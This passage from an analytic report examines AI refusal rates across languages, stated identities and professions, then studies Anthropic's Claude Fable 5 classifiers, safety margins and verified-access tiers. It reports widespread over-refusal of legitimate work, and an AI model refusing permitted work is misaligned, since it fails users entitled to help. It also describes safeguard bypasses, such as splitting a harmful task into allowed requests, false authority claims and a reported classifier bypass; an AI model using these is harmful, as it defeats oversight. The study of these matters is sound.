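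### The same request in another language

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures false refusals in many languages with harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The open model Olmo refused 47.9% of them in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic, while a Llama model refused 11.3% in Czech and 25.0% in Amharic. An operator therefore cannot label a language difficult and loosen its limit for every model.

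After extra safety training with multilingual templates, the Llama model refused none of the harmless prompts in either language. Developers can evidently remove such gaps, and a looser limit for Amharic would have reduced the pressure to do so. The correct refusal rate, h, also needs checking in each language, because a test in English is very weak evidence of how a model will respond in Somali. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7% in Somali (95% interval 3% to 12%), and Gemma-2-9B refused 100% in English but 60% in Somali.

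The gaps are much smaller for ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 such questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, which would meet a 0.5% ceiling, but 14 of its roughly 16 refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. Its refusal rate was 2.0% in Zulu (95% interval about 1.0% to 3.9%) and zero in English.

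Many language tests are too small to detect such differences. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had only 50 usable benign prompts, too few to settle whether the language effects it found were specific to harmful content.

A single request can also involve several languages. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examines translations of criminal rulings and distinguishes the language of the document, the language of the translation and the language of the instruction. A court that set a limit for "French" would have to say which of the three it meant.

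### Stated identity

Two studies in 2024 tested whether models refuse some people more than others. Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and found that the biography affected whether it refused. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short user biographies before multiple-choice questions given to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), these models made more mistakes and withheld information more often when the biography described someone who was less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the US.

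A larger study the following year found smaller effects in most newer models. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open models with 15 personas, three tasks and nine ways of wording the prompt. When asked to rate offensive text, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Llama3.2-3B 0.1%. Gemma 2 was an exception, with its 9B version refusing 13.2% of the time with a persona and almost never without one. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one, but the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. The study concludes that earlier work had overestimated persona effects. Its personas were also roles for the model to play rather than users' descriptions of themselves, so a model that declines to judge a text "as a Black person" may still treat Black users normally.

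To test the effect of users' descriptions of themselves, Haq and Saldías asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on subjects such as religion and politics. Some prompts began with a biography ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and others instead imitated African American English or Singaporean English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the biography said the user was Black than when it said he was White, and it refused few of the dialect prompts.

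Haq and Saldías conclude that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying that they belong to it. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. Gemma failed to complete about 630 sentences for the stated Black user, 116 for the imitated African American English and 95 for standard English with no biography. The imitated dialect therefore did no better than standard English, and most of the difference came from leaving out the biography. (The Singaporean English prompts did do better, with 16 failures.) Of the 1,743 failures across all the prompts, only 38 were explicit refusals on policy grounds, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. A limit on safety refusals would not count these evasions, although the user still gets no answer and the racial gap remains.

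*Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked current models political questions on behalf of users with different biographies. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. Llama 4 Scout refused 7.8% overall, but 13.5% when the biography suggested a conservative user and 3.1% when it suggested a left-leaning one. It would meet an 8% ceiling even though it refused the apparently conservative users more than four times as often as the apparently left-leaning ones for the same questions. This kind of test is therefore still necessary for newer models.

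### Requests from professionals

Lawyers, soldiers and security staff deal with violence and crime at work, so they send requests that look dangerous. Test sets built from such work show how much refusal rates depend on the mix of requests, and a few also test whether stating one's profession reduces refusals.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) studied four small open models that a court could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They gave each model 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments and asked it to extract the key information. Half the runs began with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

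| Model | German, without and with role | French, without and with role | English, without and with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6%, 28.5% | 12.5%, 23.4% | 18.8%, 69.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.8%, 2.5% | 1.1%, 19.3% | 1.4%, 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.4%, 0.1% | 0.5%, 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1%, 0.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.2% |

The researchers gave each model the same paragraphs both ways, so they could use McNemar's test, which counts only paragraphs where the outcome changed. If the role made no difference, changes from answer to refusal would be about as common as changes from refusal to answer. For Llama and Apertus, the increase was statistically significant in all three languages.

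The table also shows why a buyer cannot test profession and language separately. In German, the role adds 2.9 points to Llama's refusal rate. Adding the same amount to its English rate would give 21.7%, less than a third of the rate measured with the role in English. The role clearly raised Gemma's refusals on OR-Bench prompts but not on real judgments, so benchmark results may not predict refusals on real material.

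Security staff had a similar problem with older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 43.8% for requests to help make systems harder to attack, 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, and zero for requests to read logs. A security team that mostly reads logs would therefore see a much lower rate than one that analyses malware, even if the model treated both teams the same way.

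Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when the task looked risky, so the task itself could explain some of the difference. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim but kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence of the claim's effect, but it isn't conclusive, because they describe rewording prompts that the models had refused, and the models would probably have answered some of those on a second try without the change.

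Two military tests show how little we can infer about requests from a professional label. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, used 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote to be realistic and likely to draw a refusal. Across 31 public models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asks multiple-choice questions about military doctrine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of them, while DeepSeek R1, which refused least in the first test, was among the more erratic models and refused questions in nine categories. An army could not use either result to set a single limit for military work, and the veterans' questions would greatly overstate the refusal rate in daily use because they were written to be likely to draw refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues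 work for a company that builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general models refuse too much.

Clinicians fare better in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), where 18 of 20 models refused none of 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 (1.6%, interval about 0.9% to 3.0%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. It would pass a 2% ceiling on its measured rate, although its refusals most affect people who treat patients.

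A refusal rate also counts every refusal equally, whenever it happens, so one refusal at a critical moment hardly changes a monthly average. Bianco (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that security teams should monitor how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. He cites a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, when the company's main cloud model refused to help investigate and staff lost time switching to another.

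### Whether a claimed identity should count

Anyone can type "I am a nurse". The case for taking the claim into account is that it can be informative even when nobody checks it. Suppose that 15% of people who ask a certain question about lethal doses mean harm, and that the system should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 9%, the cut-off when a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a false refusal. Without further information, it should refuse. Now suppose that 40% of the legitimate askers say they are nurses, and 10% of the harmful ones falsely say the same. Among people who make the claim, the odds of harm are

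(0.15 / 0.85) × (0.10 / 0.40) = 0.044,

which is a probability of about 4%, and the system should answer.

Attackers learn what works. If 80% of them start claiming to be nurses, the same calculation gives 26%, and the claim becomes a reason for suspicion. Campbell and colleagues suggest that something like this explains their results, because false claims of authority are a common way to trick models and training may have taught the models to treat such claims as suspicious. That would make the extra refusals understandable, but honest nurses and defenders would still be refused more often. Kucherenko and colleagues found that two of their models refused more OR-Bench prompts after a polite statement of a legal role than after an explicit instruction to ignore the usual restrictions, which is hard to defend as a judgement about risk.

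Verified-access programmes check credentials to keep false claims rare, which breaks the cycle. An organisation that runs a model for its own staff has often checked them already, since only employees can log in. It might then state their profession in the system prompt, but the Swiss results show that this can backfire, so the acceptance test should use the exact wording that staff will use.

The argument from probability does not apply to race, political views or native language. These traits are almost useless for judging whether a tax question or a request for a summary is dangerous, so the refusal rate should be the same with and without them, within a margin the buyer sets beforehand.

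A buyer can set two conditions on how a model responds when users state their profession. Claiming a relevant profession should not raise f on acceptable requests, and it should not lower h on clearly harmful ones. A model that ignores every unverified claim meets both conditions. A model that treats every claim as true meets the condition on f but fails the one on h. Llama 3.1 failed the condition on f in the Swiss test.

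## Refusal rates in deployed systems: Claude Fable 5

Evaluators choose the prompts in benchmarks and experiments, but a released model receives whatever its users send. Developers rarely publish how often their safeguards stop real requests. Anthropic has published some of this information for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

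Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to selected organisations, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. Safety classifiers check requests to Fable in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier triggers, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The trigger rate is not quite a refusal rate, because Opus 4.8 may answer the request well, answer it badly or refuse it. A buyer may still want to limit the trigger rate, because the user doesn't get the model they chose.

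### An average of under 5%

At launch, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that the company had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

Both statements can be true because few people ask about biology. If "almost all" means at least 90%, biology questions came up in at most about 5.6% of sessions, because a larger share would by itself have raised the average above 5%. Fable 5 would therefore have met a 5% limit on the average, although a biologist could hardly use it for work.

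Outside testers saw the same contrast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a set of tests that counted Fable 5's refusals as failures. The model's overall score fell only to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. A drop that large means the safeguards stopped roughly two in five questions.

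The article also covers Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for an overall rate of 22.0%. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, at least three times the average for real sessions.

When safeguards intervene, Fable can lose all credit for a task instead of having a weaker model take over. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5 and 5.1 scored zero on every task where safeguards intervened in OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test where Opus models took over, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that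 triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The safety margin

Some of these false refusals are intended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) divides cybersecurity requests into clearly harmful ones, ambiguous ones that either attackers or defenders might make, and benign ones. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the harmful and ambiguous requests, and also sets them to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

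The margin makes the false refusal rate, f, partly a policy choice. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests and the classifier blocks them as follows.

| Type of request | Received | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Ambiguous | 80 | 80 |
| Probably benign, inside the margin | 300 | 300 |
| Clearly benign | 9,600 | 10 |

The classifier blocks 4.1% of all requests. If f covers only blocks the developer didn't intend, it is 10 out of 9,600, or 0.1%. If requests inside the margin count as acceptable, f is 310 out of 9,900, or 3.1%. A security firm would also count its ambiguous requests as acceptable, which raises f to 390 out of 9,980, or 3.9%. Under a contract with a 1% ceiling on f, this system would pass or fail depending on a definition the parties may never have discussed.

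Anthropic has used both of the narrower definitions. *Redeploying Fable 5* counts blocks inside the margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which would exclude blocks inside the margin. If the developer in the example halved the margin, 150 more people would get an answer, but f would stay at 0.1% under the system card's definition.

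Anthropic gives two reasons for the margin. First, a stricter classifier misses fewer harmful requests. Second, many techniques for getting around the safeguards only let through requests slightly over the classifier's threshold, and with a wide margin those requests are probably harmless. The second reason is a better argument for accepting false refusals than any based on a fixed set of prompts, because it applies to attackers who adapt.

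It is much harder to say how wide the margin should be. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. These results are for the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic would have to repeat the attacks with a narrower margin to show what the margin contributes.

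Fallbacks can also justify a wider margin. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, a system should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 1%. If a fallback is only a tenth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, the cut-off for triggering it drops to about 0.1%. This assumes that a fallback prevents as much harm as a refusal, which is too generous because the weaker model may help the attacker. paddo points out that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

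### Counting sessions or requests

The 5% at launch is a share of sessions, and Anthropic did not define a session or say how many requests a typical one contained. If each request has an independent chance a of triggering the safeguards, the chance that a session of n requests triggers them at least once is

s = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

The table gives s for a fixed trigger rate of 0.1% per request, and the rate per request at which exactly 5% of sessions would trigger.

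| Requests in the session | Sessions that trigger, at 0.1% per request | Rate per request that gives 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.01% |

A supplier whose classifier never changes could therefore meet a 5% ceiling for a chatbot and badly exceed it for a coding agent that works for hours. An average across all sessions can also hide a high rate in long ones. Suppose 90% of sessions have 10 requests, 10% have 500, and each request has the same 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards. The safeguards then trigger in 4.8% of all sessions, which meets the ceiling, but in 39% of the long sessions.

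In practice, triggers cluster within sessions because people tend to stay on one subject. Suppose every session has 50 requests and 0.1% of all requests trigger. The triggers affect 5% of sessions if no session has more than one, but only 0.1% if every request in an affected session triggers. A biologist is probably close to the second case and a programmer whose code occasionally looks suspicious is closer to the first, so users with the same session rate can have very different experiences.

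The choice of unit also complicates comparison with Anthropic's earlier filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. The 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 version refused 0.05% of real traffic. Fable 5's "under 5%" is up to a hundred times the 2026 figure, but the two may use different units. If the 0.05% is a rate per request and triggers are independent, the 2026 version would affect about 2.5% of 50-request sessions and 22% of 500-request sessions.

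Anthropic also widened what the filters cover for Fable 5. It had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer confident that this was enough, given how much more the new model could do in a laboratory setting. A customer who used the 0.05% figure to forecast the next model's rate would therefore have been wrong even with the right unit.

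### Five months of changes

Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since launch. Most of its published figures are reductions relative to an earlier version, and the evidence about harmful requests varies from one change to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on triggers | Evidence that the system still blocks harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
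| 30 June | New cyber classifier | More false alarms in routine coding, no figure | Over 99% of attempts at one bypass blocked |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic's assurance, no figure |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Top score on a test of harmful cyber requests |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust |

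Researchers at Amazon reported a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

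The 99% figure is the rate at which the classifier correctly refused one technique, and it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles others. Anthropic also found in its tests that several less capable models could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do, so it considered the behaviour low-risk. By its own account, the company interrupted more programmers to block something that gave attackers no help they couldn't get from other models. It published the success rate but not the number of extra interruptions. A customer with a limit on false refusals in coding would at least have had a reason to ask for that number.

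Programmers still noticed a difference. According to paddo, many users insisted in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company took a day to establish that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic credits the improvement to the classifier distinguishing benign from dual-use questions more precisely. That would be a higher d′ in signal detection terms, but a more lenient threshold would also reduce fallbacks. Telling the two apart requires the share of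 harmful requests blocked before and after the change. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

The scope of the 85% reduction is not entirely clear. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. A month later, Anthropic described it as a reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is narrower because it leaves out researchers whose requests Anthropic still meant to divert. The effect on a product's total fallbacks also depends on what its users ask about. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by 68% if biology caused 80% of the product's fallbacks, but by 17% if it caused 20%.

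The 60% reduction for cybersecurity reflects both a better classifier and a new policy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, while still diverting requests to write exploits or to search compiled programs, which attackers more often need to do. Anthropic says this change accounts for part of the reduction. Fable 5 looks worse in the comparison partly because it followed the old rule, under which the system was supposed to refuse requests to check source code.

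The 60% figure is also a drop in interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The share of sessions with any intervention could fall by much less. For example, a long session that goes from five interventions to two has 60% fewer, but the safeguards still triggered in it.

Anthropic gives the fullest evidence for Fable 5.1, because it tested both whether the classifiers miss harmful requests and whether they block harmless ones. The classifiers reached the maximum score on a set of harmful cyber requests. On real traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks, they blocked much less than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. That traffic came from users of the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so Fable's users may see different rates. To test how the classifiers handle vulnerability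 searches, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. If similar probes do the first screening for Fable, the sample leaves out the requests that the screening would miss.

Fable 5.1 also held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls and back up to try a different approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on similar attempts, sending over 6,500 requests, and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but on review, one was work that Anthropic permits, and in the other 10 the testers had split a task into requests that were each allowed. The correct refusal rate, h, therefore also depends on whether one counts requests or sessions, because a classifier can follow its policy on every request and still allow a session that is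 harmful as a whole.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest version had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing on three Anthropic products. If nearly all blocks concern cybersecurity or biology, an overall reduction of 55% means that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Because Anthropic rounded the figures, the true share could be from about 60% to 90%.

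The published reductions would imply a current rate of roughly 0.5% if the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions at launch, half for biology and half for cybersecurity, and if each reduction applies equally to sessions on every product. Biology would now account for 2% × 0.15 × 0.60, or 0.18%, and cybersecurity for 2% × 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.32%. If the June classifier had first doubled the cyber triggers, the total would be about 0.8%. The estimate depends on several guesses, and Anthropic has not confirmed any figure like it.

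Even so, a fixed band would have become outdated. A buyer who accepted Fable 5 on condition that its safeguards trigger in 2% to 5% of sessions would probably have to reject Fable 5.2 because its safeguards trigger too rarely. The drop in the trigger rate is a good reason to test h again, but according to Anthropic the safeguards are no weaker.

### Separate limits for verified users

Much of what Fable blocks is ordinary work for a security team or a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models "block most cyber work". In response, Anthropic checks who some customers are and gives them a version with looser safeguards.

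These programmes have expanded along with the public model. In June, most organisations with access to Mythos 5 were members of Project Glasswing, a group that protects critical software. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program. In October, it divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers so security teams can apply for the level of access their work requires. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 through both programmes.

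In effect, Anthropic sets a separate limit for each population, as the British breast-screening programme does for first and later screenings. The limits differ because the harmful share of requests, p, should be much lower among vetted customers. In the earlier hospital example, with p at 2% and a harmful answer 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the best f was 18.1% and the best h was 99.6%. If those figures describe the public and vetting reduces p to 0.02%, the best f for vetted users is 1.3% and the best h is 90.5%. Despite the lower h, the system would answer only about two harmful requests in every 100,000 requests from vetted users, compared with about nine from the public.

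That calculation depends on the vetting. If an attacker steals or rents a verified account, the looser limit doesn't protect anyone, so an operator has to watch for misuse and measure h separately in each tier.

Vetting also shifts some refusals to the application stage, where nobody counts them. If the programme turns a researcher away, all her later requests about virology may be diverted, but no trigger rate includes the decision that caused this. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access abroad. A security team in Kenya with the same need and honest intentions as one in Ohio would have had no way to qualify.

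When professionals move to a verified version, the public model's trigger rate falls even if its classifier stays the same. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 40 of 1,000 sessions, and security staff account for 30 of the sessions and 20 of the triggers. Once the staff switch versions, the public model's rate drops from 4% to 2.1%. A buyer comparing rates before and after a programme opens should therefore ask for both rates to be measured on the same sample of requests.

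### Complaints and Anthropic's defence

Some users ran into the safeguards immediately. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports a complaint from Mike Famulare, who models diseases for the Gates Foundation, that Fable 5 fell back in Claude Code. It also reports that such switches can happen on a user's first turn. The headline is misleading, since the 5% covers every kind of trigger, not just greetings. The outlet calls the switch silent, whereas Anthropic had said that it would always inform the user. This matters because customers can check a supplier's trigger rate only if the product shows them a record of each fallback.

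Others complained that the safeguards hindered their work. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that the safeguards prevent testers from measuring Fable 5's abilities directly. Testers can report what the whole service does, which is what a customer gets, but they can't separate the model from its filters without access to Mythos.

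Anthropic's defence is that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, and that it considered the possible harm from misuse in biology catastrophic. It also argues that falling back to a capable model is much better than refusing. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the cyber and biology filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but argues that Anthropic was within its rights and acted consistently with its stated views.

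The defence is fairly strong for biologists. The new classifier arrived eight weeks after launch, which fits Anthropic's estimate of the delay. Until then, a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, provided the switch was visible. People in other fields got a better model two months earlier than if the release had waited for the new classifier.

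This defence is weaker for programmers, who used Fable 5 in June and can compare it with the version Anthropic returned in July, whose classifier interrupted them more often. The defence also does not establish how wide the margin had to be, because Anthropic could have launched with a somewhat narrower one.

Users can't settle the argument themselves because the announcements omit several of the necessary figures. Anthropic gave a ceiling on the average trigger rate at launch, but not the rate itself or separate rates for biology and cybersecurity. It also did not say how many more coding requests the June classifier flagged or, most importantly, what share of all triggers fell on acceptable requests. A 5% session rate would affect far more acceptable requests if that share were nine in ten than if it were one in ten. Anthropic could estimate the share by having reviewers label a random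 sample of triggered requests, and could publish it with separate figures for requests inside the safety margin and those the classifier was never meant to block.
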